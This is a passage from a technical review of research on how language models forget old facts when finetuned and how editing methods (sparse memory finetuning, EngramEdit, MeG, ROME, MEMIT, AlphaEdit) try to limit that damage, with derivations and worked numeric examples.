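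The formula also suggests why contradictions might be worse. Assume the answer vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. For an unfamiliar person, the model gives each of 20 languages a probability of 0.05, so the middle factor for "French" is −0.05 when the right answer is "English". For a contradiction, where the model gives "French" a probability of 0.99, the factor is −0.99. The first step of learning a contradiction therefore lowers the "French" score of every other French speaker with an overlapping key about 20 times as much. Some of these reductions would cancel out if other contradictions replaced "English" with "French". Nobody has tested this prediction, but an experiment could check whether old facts that share an answer with the overwritten ones disappear first.

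### A shift shared by all the facts

A model can also lose access to old facts together while still storing them. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small eight-layer transformers on biographies of 4,000 made-up people. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, in half. The answers for people in group A all came from one half, and those for group B came from the other. They then finetuned the models on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

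In the version with feed-forward blocks, recall of group A's facts fell to 53%. It then rose to 93%, even though the model never saw those facts again, and later fell to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall fell slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model in which every key has a common part and an individual part:

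*kᵢ* = √α *μ* + √(1 − α) *eᵢ*

The vector *μ* is the same for all facts, *eᵢ* is specific to one fact, and α determines how much the keys share, so any two keys overlap by about α. If the errors on the new facts also have something in common, such as too little probability on group B's answers, training moves the internal vectors of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The model then ranks group B's answers above group A's, but the differences between group A's facts remain. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in their own half for 97% of those facts.

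The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales each vector to a fixed length. When the vectors share a large common shift, rescaling shrinks the part of each vector that identifies its fact. This helps while those parts lead to wrong answers for the new facts, but hurts once they lead to the right ones, so training reverses the shift. Changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline.

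Palit and colleagues looked for the same shift in a pretrained model by finetuning OLMo 2 1B on new facts. They tested it on 422 CounterFact facts, 87% of which it had recalled before finetuning. They treated the total change to each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each map one input pattern to one output pattern. They then removed the largest piece, called the top singular direction, from each of the 112 matrices in the transformer blocks. On average, this piece made up about 15% of the squared size of the change.

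| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled, before → after removal | New facts recalled, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up people | 80 | 28% → 77% | 3% → 1% |
| Made-up people | 400 | 38% → 70% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% → 88% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% → 79% | 100% → 66% |

Removing a random piece of the same size had no effect on the old facts. Removing the top direction did make the model lose many new facts, but it did more than undo some of the training. When the edited model recalled 34% of the product facts, it recalled 88% of the old ones. At the point in ordinary training where the model recalled 34% of the product facts, it recalled only 73% of the old ones.

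Without this edit, the model partly recovered the old facts during training on made-up people but not on products. A product's name often hints at its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training creates no pressure to reverse it. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differ in other ways too.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because in both the effect on an old fact is the new fact's error multiplied by the overlap between the two facts' keys. When the errors agree, the old facts mostly shift together. When the new answers are as varied as the old ones, most of this shift cancels out and differences in overlap matter more. Kaplan and colleagues used varied countries and found that the vectors of known places moved relative to one another instead of all together.

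Some of the damage in GPT-2 resembles a common shift. At step 80, OLMo had lost most of its old facts and learned only 3% of the new ones. Similarly, GPT-2 with 8,000 plastic neurons lost over half of the old facts while learning 6% of the contradictions. Palit and colleagues also found that higher learning rates deepen the collapse, and the rate for GPT-2 small was 50 times the rate they used for OLMo. But fewer new facts made the collapse shallower in their small transformers, which doesn't fit the severe damage from 10 contradictions. Removing the top direction from the weight changes in GPT-2 would show how many of the 2,000 facts were still there.

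### What this means for choosing neurons by use

Neither account includes a neuron's training history. The masks in Clemente and colleagues' experiments restrict which outputs of a matrix can change, and every output of a matrix reads the same input vector. If one step on a new fact with input *x*_new changes the weights of output *i* in proportion to its gradient *gᵢ*, the output on old text changes by

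−η × *gᵢ* × (*x*_new · *x*_old)

The overlap in brackets is the same for every output of the matrix. Choosing plastic neurons therefore lets an editor affect how much a disturbance matters to the rest of the model, but not how much of it carries over to the old text. The common shift also isn't confined to one part of the model. In the small transformers with feed-forward blocks, Palit and colleagues traced 46% of it to the feed-forward weights and 47% to the attention value and output weights. Freezing some of the neurons would leave the others subject to the same shift.

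Kaplan and colleagues also tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights with high Fisher information. Once the model had learned roughly 95% of the unfamiliar facts, it recalled 82.6% of the held-out known ones, compared with 78.0% after ordinary finetuning. A stronger penalty raised this to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. This is a small benefit for a method that protects weights according to their use, but the test may understate what is possible because Kaplan and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, which can miss weights that well-learned facts depend on.

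They had more success with self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. They saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then trained on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. The model learned 93.4% of the unfamiliar facts and recalled 90.8% of the held-out ones. If a new fact contradicted a stored one, however, the copy would confidently predict the old answer, and the penalty would push the model back towards it. An editor would probably have to apply the penalty only to text that doesn't involve the contradicted fact.

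### Detecting a conflict before training

Clemente and colleagues propose checking each fact before training a model on it. Their classifier labels each statement as familiar, novel or contradicting. The model first runs a forward and a backward pass on the statement without changing any weights. The classifier then receives the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles of the activations and gradients in each layer.

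They tried two standard kinds of classifier, support vector machines and random forests. Their best reported accuracy was 99.5% with a GPT-2 model they had finetuned on 1,000 facts to make those facts familiar, and 94.7% with the original pretrained model and the 600 facts they could show it had stored. Guessing would give about 33%.

In the finetuned model, gradients alone gave 92% accuracy, compared with about 80% for activations. Familiar facts have near-zero gradients, which probably makes them easy to recognise. In the pretrained model, gradients and activations each gave about 91%.

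The record of past use barely changed the classifiers' accuracy. When Clemente and colleagues normalised the statistics by each neuron's historical activation and gradient, accuracy on the pretrained model went from 94.4% to 94.7% for the support vector machine and from 92.8% to 92.5% for the random forest. The classifier also works without the model's internal state. Using only statistics of the model's output probabilities, it reached 98.3% on the pretrained model and 97.8% on the finetuned one.

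These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary text, because many of the novel facts are obviously fictional. A larger GPT model adapted them from real facts, turning "One can get to Autonomous University of Madrid by navigating Spain" into a statement about the "Floating Academia of Zephyria" and the "Cloud Realms". A classifier can recognise such a sentence by its strange words, without any information about what the model knows. A harder test would use real but obscure people with ordinary names.

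The contradictions are also easy to spot, because they are short statements ending in an answer to which the model assigns a low probability. In ordinary text, an unlikely answer may not conflict with anything. If the model has stored the fact that someone speaks French, new text describing her as an English speaker may only add a second language. Clemente and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are simple and that real conflicts vary in degree.

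The test also used equal or nearly equal numbers of each kind of statement, while contradictions may be rare in practice. If 100 of 10,000 statements were contradictions and the classifier were wrong 5% of the time on each kind, it would catch 95 contradictions and raise 495 false alarms. About five in six of its warnings would then be wrong.

Detecting a real contradiction doesn't settle how to handle it. Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping both versions with their context, as people do when they remember that Pluto used to count as a planet, but they haven't tested this. A statement such as "Until 2006, astronomers classed Pluto as a planet" would add a fact instead of reversing one. But its key would probably overlap strongly with the keys of other facts about Pluto, so by Kaplan and colleagues' account, learning it could still disturb those facts.

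## Is it better to choose units that the new fact uses and other text rarely does?

The plastic neurons in GPT-2 learned slowly, probably because the model used them as little for the new facts as for the old ones. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead train units that the model uses a lot for the new fact and rarely for general text. In their main test, the model's score on unrelated questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after full finetuning of an ordinary model. Clemente and colleagues apply a similar idea to ordinary layers with their "specific" neurons, but Lin and colleagues' method needs a special kind of layer in which nearly all units are completely inactive on any given token.

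### A layer with a million slots

A memory layer replaces the feed-forward block in one transformer layer with a large table of slots. Each slot has a key and a value, which are both learned vectors. For each token, the layer computes a query from the token's vector, finds the *k* slots whose keys match it best, and adds up their values:

output = Σᵢ *sᵢvᵢ*, summed over the *k* best slots

The proportions *sᵢ* come from the match scores and sum to one, as in attention. A gate then rescales the result according to the token's vector. The other slots contribute exactly zero.

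Lin and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and put a memory layer with a million slots at layer 12 of 22. Four heads each read 32 slots, so the model makes 128 reads per token, or about one slot in 8,000.

A slot's key works like a neuron's incoming weights, and its value like the outgoing weights. Lin and colleagues change only the values, so finetuning can't change which slots the model reads for a given text. If the model reads none of the changed slots for a passage, its output on that passage stays exactly the same. They choose from slots that the model already reads for the new fact, so they don't have to change any keys.

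### Scoring the slots

Training every slot that the new text reaches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar and other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that picks out words that are frequent in one document and rare in others:

score of slot *i* = (reads of slot *i* in the new batch ÷ all reads in the new batch) × ln((*B* + 1) ÷ (*bᵢ* + 1))

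Here *B* is the number of background batches, and *bᵢ* is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot *i* at least once. The background was 1,000 random batches of web text similar to the pretraining text. At each training step, only the *t* slots with the highest scores can change.

The table gives scores for five hypothetical slots when the new batch makes 1,000 reads.

| Slot | Reads in the new batch | Background batches that read it | Score |
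|---|---|---|---|
| J | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| K | 10 | 9 | 0.046 |
| L | 100 | 500 | 0.069 |
| M | 10 | 1 | 0.062 |
| N | 10 | 0 | 0.069 |

Raw counts would rank slot J above slot K. TF-IDF ranks K higher, because J scores 0.05 × ln(1001/1001) = 0 and K scores 0.01 × ln(1001/10) = 0.046.

TF-IDF mostly protects slots that nearly all text uses and is less strict about moderately common ones. The model reads slot L in half of the background batches, but L scores as high as slot N, which the model reads in none of them. Rare facts also get little protection. Suppose the one background batch in which the model reads slot M contains a fact that depends on M. M's score is only 10% lower than N's, so training may well overwrite that fact.

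### Learning 1,000 facts in sequence

For the main test, Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset into statements. The model learned the statements one at a time, and each batch held 64 paraphrases of a single statement. Such narrow batches make forgetting likely. With *t* = 500, the method changed at most 500 of the million slots at each step.

They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. F1 fell by 89% with full finetuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, although all three methods learned the new facts about equally well.

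These falls are relative to a low starting score. An ordinary model trained with a learning rate too small to have any effect scored 0.14, so an 89% fall would leave it at about 0.015. The memory model also started with a somewhat higher score, since it is a different pretrained model.

Lin and colleagues also tested the method on documents. They split the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, into 1,824 passages. The model took one training step per passage, on a batch of synthetic variations of that passage. They raised *t* to 10,000 because each batch contained more information. Full finetuning and LoRA matched the new method's score on the 100 questions but caused more forgetting.

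To see how many slots a fact needs, Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model reads both for every paraphrase of the fact and for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. The fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna had 169 such slots, and training 25 slots per step was enough for the model to answer correctly. The fact about the first US-born winner of golf's British Open had 193, and the model needed 100 per step. TF-IDF tended to choose slots that the model reads around the ends of names, although the ranking was computed without the question.

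### How much does the background count contribute?

Lin and colleagues also ranked the slots by raw counts, without the background term. With 500 slots, the model learned about as well as it did with the original ranking but forgot more. With 50 slots, raw counts did worse on both the new facts and the unrelated tests, and the gap between the two rankings grew. A likely reason is that the 50 most-read slots are mostly general ones, while a list of 500 also includes slots specific to the fact.

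This is better evidence for choosing units by use than the experiments on plastic neurons, because the two conditions use the same model, number of slots and kind of weights, and differ only in the ranking. However, Lin and colleagues didn't train a random selection of the slots that the new batch reads, or the rarest of those slots regardless of how often the batch reads them. Those tests would show whether an editor needs both parts of the score or only has to avoid the most common slots.

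The memory layer alone didn't prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues finetuned the whole memory model, its loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reached 3.87, compared with about 1.5 for the ordinary model before it learned anything new.

The choice of background text also matters. When Lin and colleagues counted background use on the TriviaQA questions themselves, the model learned slightly less and forgot much more, because slots that general text uses could still look rare. Counting on NaturalQuestions gave about the same result as counting on web text, even though forgetting was also measured on NaturalQuestions. They point out that TF-IDF finds slots shared by many of those questions. A slot that only one question uses keeps a high score, as slot M does.

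Differences in optimiser complicate the comparison with other methods. Lin and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, for full finetuning and LoRA, but SGD for the memory slots. SGD is a simpler optimiser that doesn't keep changing a slot after it has left the selected set. They report that sparse memory finetuning forgot less even when every method used AdamW, and that SGD reduced its forgetting further.

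The best LoRA run with SGD reached an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts, and its NaturalQuestions score fell 36%, from 0.14 to 0.09. That is half the fall reported for LoRA with AdamW. But sparse memory finetuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts, so the optimiser doesn't explain all of its advantage over LoRA.

### Adding memory to existing models

Few released models have a memory layer of this kind. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three feed-forward blocks of Qwen-2.5-0.5B with new memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general assistant conversations to repair it before teaching it any facts.

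They also propose a different score, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

KL score = *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the slot's share of reads in the new batch and *q* is its share of background use. Goyal and colleagues calculate *q* from the number of background batches that read each slot, which is the same information that TF-IDF uses. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the two scores are then related by

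KL score = TF-IDF score + *p* × ln(*p* × *D*)

where *D* is the same for every slot. The extra term depends only on the new batch, so this version of the KL score shifts the choice towards slots that the new batch reads most. It adds nothing about what other text needs.

In Goyal and colleagues' plots, TF-IDF preserved performance on NaturalQuestions slightly better when the model trained on TriviaQA, while the KL score gave more stable results with SimpleQA. They attribute this stability partly to a constraint that keeps the model close to the background. But the KL score only ranks slots and doesn't limit how far the chosen ones move.

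A month later, the same four researchers ran a larger comparison in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They trained the same Qwen model on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a four-choice medical exam. They either replaced three feed-forward blocks with memory layers or kept the blocks and added a memory layer beside each one. The second design multiplied the memory's output by a small number, initially 0.01, which training could adjust in one variant. Each memory layer had 16,384 slots, and at most 512 could change per step.

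| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Replaced blocks, KL | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| Replaced blocks, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.50 | 20.7% |
| Added memory, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Added memory, adjustable scale, KL | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |
| Added memory, adjustable scale, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.46 | 24.5% |
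| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

Replacing the blocks did lasting damage. Adding memory beside them preserved the old abilities much better than LoRA or full finetuning, but the model also learned less. With TF-IDF and a fixed scale, it learned and forgot almost nothing. The table doesn't show that sparse memory forgets less for the same amount of learning, because LoRA might also have forgotten little if Gupta and colleagues had stopped it after a gain of 2.5 points. They acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of sparse updates and the earlier training on general conversations.

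In this study, *q* is the slot's share of individual background reads, so the two scores can disagree sharply. Suppose a slot gets 5% of the reads in the new batch and 1% of the background reads, and every background batch reads it. Its TF-IDF score is zero, but its KL score is 0.05 × ln 5 = 0.08. A slot with 1% of the new reads and 0.01% of the background reads has a KL score of only 0.046. The KL score therefore allows changes to a slot that all text uses, as long as the new text uses it even more. That may be why the KL versions learned more with added memory and lost more TriviaQA accuracy. Gupta and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

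These two studies are at best a partial replication, because they come from one group, use one small model, and don't compare the background scores with raw counts or random slots.

### Memory that depends on the words

In another design, the words in the text determine which memory the model uses. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive tokens such as "Eiffel Tower". At each position, it looks up the embeddings of the n-grams that end there and combines them with its other information about the token. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edit facts by changing only these embeddings. They ran their experiments on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram embeddings. They report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use related designs.

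An editor can measure how often an n-gram is used by counting it in text, without running the model. Cai and colleagues counted n-grams in up to three million Wikipedia articles.

Their method first asks the model for four rephrasings of the prompt. It then finds a vector δ that would make the model give the new answer if it were added to the memory's output at the last token of the subject. Finally, it spreads this change over the embeddings of the n-grams that end there, by minimising

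Σ (change produced − change wanted)² + Σⱼ *λⱼ* ‖*uⱼ*‖²

The first sum covers all the prompts in a batch of edits. In the second, *uⱼ* is the change to embedding *j*, and the penalty *λⱼ* is larger for shorter and more frequent n-grams.

Suppose the edit concerns the anthem of France, and the prompt contains "official anthem of France". For simplicity, assume that only "of France" and the full four-word phrase can change. "Of France" is among the most frequent pairs in the corpus and gets a penalty of 0.86 under the settings in the experiments, while the four-word phrase never occurs there and gets 0.06. At the minimum, "of France" receives 6% of δ and the longer phrase receives 89%. The remaining 5% is left out because an exact match would add more in penalties than it would remove in error.

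Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how much such changes disturb other text:

average squared change in the memory's output ≤ *s* × Σⱼ *pⱼ* ‖*uⱼ*‖²

Here *pⱼ* is the probability that a position in unrelated text uses n-gram *j*, and *s* is the largest number of edited n-grams that can occur at one position. The proof starts from the fact that the output at any position changes by the sum of the updates for the n-grams that occur there. The squared length of a sum of up to *s* vectors is at most *s* times the sum of their squared lengths. Averaging over the text then multiplies the squared length of each n-gram's update by *pⱼ*.

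In the anthem example, suppose "of France" occurs at one position in 1,000, the longer phrase occurs at one in a million, and δ has length 1. The bound is then 2 × (0.001 × 0.06² + 0.000001 × 0.89²), or about 0.000009. If the two embeddings shared the same total change equally, the bound would be about 0.00045, roughly 50 times as large.

The bound covers the memory's output when the model simply adds the embeddings together. It doesn't limit changes in the model's answers, since later layers could amplify a small disturbance. It also limits only the average change, so a rare fact that uses an edited n-gram could change completely while the average stays tiny. Cai and colleagues don't know the true probability that each n-gram appears in unrelated text, so they use length and frequency as a guide. Their penalties differ by a factor of at most about 14, while n-gram frequencies can differ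 by a factor of many thousands.

### Rare n-grams protect more and generalise less

Cai and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 edits from CounterFact, varying which lengths of n-gram could change. Before the edits, the model preferred the correct answer to the edit's false one for 86.8% of neighbouring facts.

| Lengths that could change | Success on edited prompts | Success on rephrasings | Neighbouring facts correct |
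|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 74.6% |
| 2 to 4 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| 2 only | 98.3% | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| 3 only | 90.3% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| 4 only | 68.9% | 57.8% | 87.4% |

Changing single tokens, the most widely shared units, damaged many neighbouring facts and brought no benefit. Changing runs of four tokens protected the neighbours completely, but the edit often failed on a rephrased prompt because the model no longer looked up the changed embedding. The best unit for an edit is therefore one that unrelated text rarely uses but other wordings of the same fact still do. Without the four generated rephrasings, success on new rephrasings fell from 97.0% to 75.0%.

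The penalty on frequent n-grams made little difference. Without it, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 85.2% to 84.7%, which is within the margin of error. Ordinary gradient training of the n-grams at the end of the subject's name, without the penalty, also gave 85.2%. Most of the protection for neighbouring facts seems to come from the lookup and from leaving single tokens unchanged.

The remaining damage does occur mostly where units are shared. After the edits, the model got about 3% of the neighbouring prompts it had previously answered correctly wrong, and 92% of those contained an n-gram that some edit had changed. Edits also interfered with each other. In a longer run of 5,000 edits, only 8.7% of the facts shared an n-gram with another edited fact, but these included 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their own prompts.

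These edits all contradict facts about the real world, and many of the neighbouring facts share the old answer. Yet the edits did little harm to other facts, unlike the contradicting updates in GPT-2. This suggests that the harm depends largely on how widely the model uses the changed weights for other text. The comparison isn't exact, because the GPT-2 experiments counted facts the model could still recall, while this test measures only which of two answers the model prefers.

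### Adding a new neuron

An editor could also avoid searching for underused units by adding new ones. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) adds one neuron to a feed-forward block. One neuron with fixed weights couldn't store thousands of different answers, so the method, MeG, gives it new weights for every question.

They first train a separate set of weights for each fact, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They then train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a desired output in small steps, to produce the right weights from an encoding of the question. The edited facts are therefore stored in the diffusion model, and the new neuron passes them to the language model.

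A third network, the router, detects whether a question concerns an edited fact. Wan and colleagues assign each edited question at random to one of ten categories and train the router to predict the category. Its predictions are confident for questions similar to the training questions and uncertain for others. When a prediction is uncertain, MeG sets the new neuron's weights to zero, so the language model runs unchanged.

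They made 10,000 edits to Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, using question-and-answer pairs from the ZsRE dataset. The edited model gave the new answer to 95% of the edited questions and 60% of rephrased ones. Its answers to 91% of unrelated questions stayed the same, compared with 18% for the best other editing method they tested.

Without the router, the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 91% to 49%. The new neuron changed about half of these answers when it was active, even though no old fact depended on it and training had never used it for anything else. On CounterFact, only 72% of unrelated answers stayed the same even with the router, perhaps because the unrelated questions there are closer in form to the edited ones.

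MeG needs three extra networks, including the one that encodes the question, but with a shortened diffusion process it adds only about 0.03 seconds per question. Wan and colleagues tried replacing the diffusion model with a simpler network. In Llama-3-8B, the simpler network preserved slightly more of the answers to unrelated questions, but success on rephrased questions fell from 61% to 45%.

### What carries over to ordinary layers

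Lin and colleagues suggest that sparse updates may be useful more generally, but they tested them only in memory layers. The TF-IDF score can't be applied unchanged to ordinary neurons. In a gated feed-forward block, almost every neuron has a nonzero activation on every token, so it would appear in every background batch and score zero. Even a ReLU neuron that is active on only one token in 1,000 would appear in about 98% of batches of 4,096 tokens, if its activations were spread at random. In Lin and colleagues' memory layer, by contrast, a batch of that size makes about 524,000 reads across a million slots, so many slots go unread.

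The bound from EngramEdit adapts more easily. If an editor changes the outgoing weights of *n* neurons in one block, and Δⱼ is the change for neuron *j*, the same proof gives

average squared change in the block's output ≤ *n* × Σⱼ *mⱼ* ‖Δⱼ‖²

where *mⱼ* is the neuron's average squared activation on background text. To produce a given change in the output for a new fact while keeping this bound as low as possible, each neuron should contribute in proportion to

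*aⱼ*² ÷ *mⱼ*

where *aⱼ* is its activation on the new fact. The table applies this to three hypothetical neurons.

| Neuron | Activation on the new fact | Average squared activation on background text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy on all text | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Active mainly on the new fact | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Quiet on all text | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The quiet neuron is no better than the busy one, because it would need a much larger change, as in the earlier example of plastic and stubborn neurons. Methods that look for the neurons behind one fact and discard those that appear for many facts make a similar comparison.

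However, the guarantee is much weaker in an ordinary block than in a memory layer. In EngramEdit's default setting, at most three edited n-grams can occur at one position, so *s* is at most 3. In an ordinary block, an edit may change thousands of simultaneously active neurons, so *n* is in the thousands and the bound may be far above the real disturbance. The real disturbance depends on which neurons are active together, because their effects on the output can add up or cancel out. Scores for individual neurons don't measure this.

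## How do some editing methods avoid heavily used directions rather than heavily used neurons?

ROME and MEMIT, the two methods that Clemente and colleagues compared with neuron selection, measure which combinations of neuron activity are common in background text. They use this to calculate the change to a layer's outgoing weights that least alters the layer's output on that text. They can find little-used combinations that a ranking of single neurons misses, because two neurons may both be active on all text while some combination of their activity never occurs.

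### A free direction between two busy neurons

Suppose two neurons always fire together on background text, so that their key (the list of their activations) is (1, 1) on every token. Any measure of activity would rate both as heavily used. An editor applies the edit (1, −1), which adds 1 to the first neuron's outgoing weight towards "Rome" and subtracts 1 from the second's. On background text the two changes cancel, since 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. A new subject that activates only the first neuron has the key (1, 0), so the edit raises its score for "Rome" by 1.

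A direction is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that describes a pattern of activation. In an example with two neurons, background text uses the direction (1, 1) on every token and never uses (1, −1), although both neurons are heavily used. An edit along (1, −1) therefore changes nothing on this text, but a bound based on each neuron's own average squared activation, like the one adapted from EngramEdit, guarantees only that the average squared change is at most 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

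### The usage measure in ROME

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng and colleagues run the model on a sample of Wikipedia text and record the use of every direction in one matrix:

*C* = Σ *k kᵀ*, summed over the keys *k* from the sample

Each diagonal entry of *C* is the sum of one neuron's squared activations, an ordinary measure of its activity. Each of the other entries is the sum of the products of two neurons' activations, so these entries show which neurons fire together. The use of a direction *u* is *uᵀCu*, the sum of the squares of *u* · *k*. In the two-neuron example, one background token gives a *C* whose four entries are all 1, so the use of (1, 1) is 4 and the use of (1, −1) is 0.

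If an editor adds a matrix *D* to the outgoing weights, the block's output for a key *k* changes by *Dk*. Squaring these changes and adding them up over the sample gives tr(*D C Dᵀ*), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The best edit for a new fact therefore solves this problem:

minimise tr(*D C Dᵀ*) subject to *Dk* = *r*

Here *k* is the new fact's key and *r* is the change in output that the fact needs. Each row *d* of *D* produces one coordinate of the output, so the rows separate. Call the coordinate's required change ρ. At the minimum, the gradient of the disturbance *d C dᵀ*, which is 2*C dᵀ*, must be a multiple of *k*. Otherwise the editor could adjust *d* to reduce the disturbance without changing *dk*. So *dᵀ* = μ*C*⁻¹*k* for some number μ, and the condition *dk* = ρ gives μ = ρ ÷ (*kᵀC*⁻¹*k*). Stacking the rows gives

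*D* = *r* (*C*⁻¹*k*)*ᵀ* ÷ (*kᵀC*⁻¹*k*)

*D* has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Meng and colleagues start from a slightly different problem, in which the new matrix must reproduce all the stored values as closely as possible. If the old weights already fit those values as well as any weights could, the extra error from the edit is exactly tr(*D C Dᵀ*), so both problems have the same solution.

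Suppose two neurons have total squared activations of 100 and 1 and don't tend to fire together, so *C* = diag(100, 1). The new fact has the key (1, 1), and storing it requires changing a single output by 1.

- The usage-aware edit uses *C*⁻¹*k* = (0.01, 1) and *kᵀC*⁻¹*k* = 1.01, so it is about (0.01, 0.99). Its disturbance is 100 × 0.0099² + 1 × 0.99² = 0.99.
- The plain edit, the smallest weight change that works, is (0.5, 0.5). Its disturbance is 100 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 25.25.

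When *C* is diagonal, as here, the formula divides the change between neurons just as the single-neuron score derived from EngramEdit's bound does. That score lacks the off-diagonal entries, which measure how much neurons fire together. If two neurons almost always fire together, so that *C* has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere, the formula gives the edit (1, −0.99) for the key (1, 0). This edit has a disturbance of 0.02, compared with 1 for an edit to the first neuron alone.

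The formula also changes how much an edit affects old facts. An edit carries over to them through the overlap *k*_new · *k*_old. Neuron masks leave this overlap unchanged, but ROME replaces it with *k*_new*ᵀC*⁻¹*k*_old. If all keys share a common part, as in the account by Palit and colleagues, that part is heavily used according to *C*, and the edit mostly avoids it.

But the formula minimises a total, to which rare text contributes little, so the usage-aware edit protects common text partly by doing more damage to text that depends on rarely used directions. With *C* = diag(100, 1), the edit changes the output by 0.01 for an old key (1, 0) and by 0.99 for an old key (0, 1), instead of by 0.5 for each.

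### How ROME finds the key and the new value

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues add noise to the subject's tokens and then restore the model's internal vectors one at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring a feed-forward output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. ROME therefore edits one feed-forward block in the middle layers.

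The key is the average of the neuron activations at the subject's last token, over texts that put random words before the subject. To find the new value, ROME uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes it as a tower. The required change *r* is the new value minus the block's current output. ROME changes only outgoing weights, so the neurons in that block still respond to the same text as before.

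### Many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extend the method to large batches under the name MEMIT. ROME has to produce its one new value exactly. With thousands of new facts, MEMIT instead accepts some error on each and balances it against the disturbance to old keys. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and the columns of *R* are the changes they need, the solution is

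*D* = *R K*₁*ᵀ* (λ*A* + *K*₁*K*₁*ᵀ*)⁻¹

where *A* is the average of *k kᵀ* over background text. The weight λ sets how much the old associations count against the new ones, and a typical value is 15,000.

A single new key shows what λ does. The formula then points the edit in the same direction as ROME but delivers only a fraction of the required change:

fraction delivered = *s* ÷ (1 + *s*), where *s* = (*kᵀA*⁻¹*k*) ÷ λ

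With *A* = diag(100, 1) and *k* = (1, 1), the edit makes 99% of the change at λ = 0.01, 50% at λ = 1 and 9% at λ = 10. In a real model, *kᵀA*⁻¹*k* measures how unusual a key is, and its average over the background sample equals the number of neurons in the block. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons per block, so at λ = 15,000 the edit makes about 49% of the change for a key of average rarity, and more for rarer keys. GPT-2 small has 3,072, so the figure would be 17% at the same λ. If Clemente and colleagues kept the usual λ, this may be one reason MEMIT learned so few contradictions in that model.

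MEMIT also divides the change between several layers, six in the case of GPT-J. The edit to the first layer is meant to produce a sixth of the change, the edit to the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last, which is meant to produce all the rest. A later edit can therefore make up part of an earlier one's shortfall.

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with question-and-answer pairs from ZsRE, MEMIT gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions and 89.7% of the rephrased ones. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, close to the 27.0% before editing. ROME, which had to insert the facts one after another, reached 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on unrelated facts. ROME computes *C* from Wikipedia text alone, so it does not avoid the directions that earlier edits used unless background text also uses them.

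### Forbidding the busy directions

MEMIT discourages changes along heavily used directions. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, forbid them. AlphaEdit first collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and forms the same kind of matrix *C*. It then splits *C* into perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that gives its use. It discards every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01, places the others side by side in a matrix *U*, and forms the projection

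*P* = *U Uᵀ*

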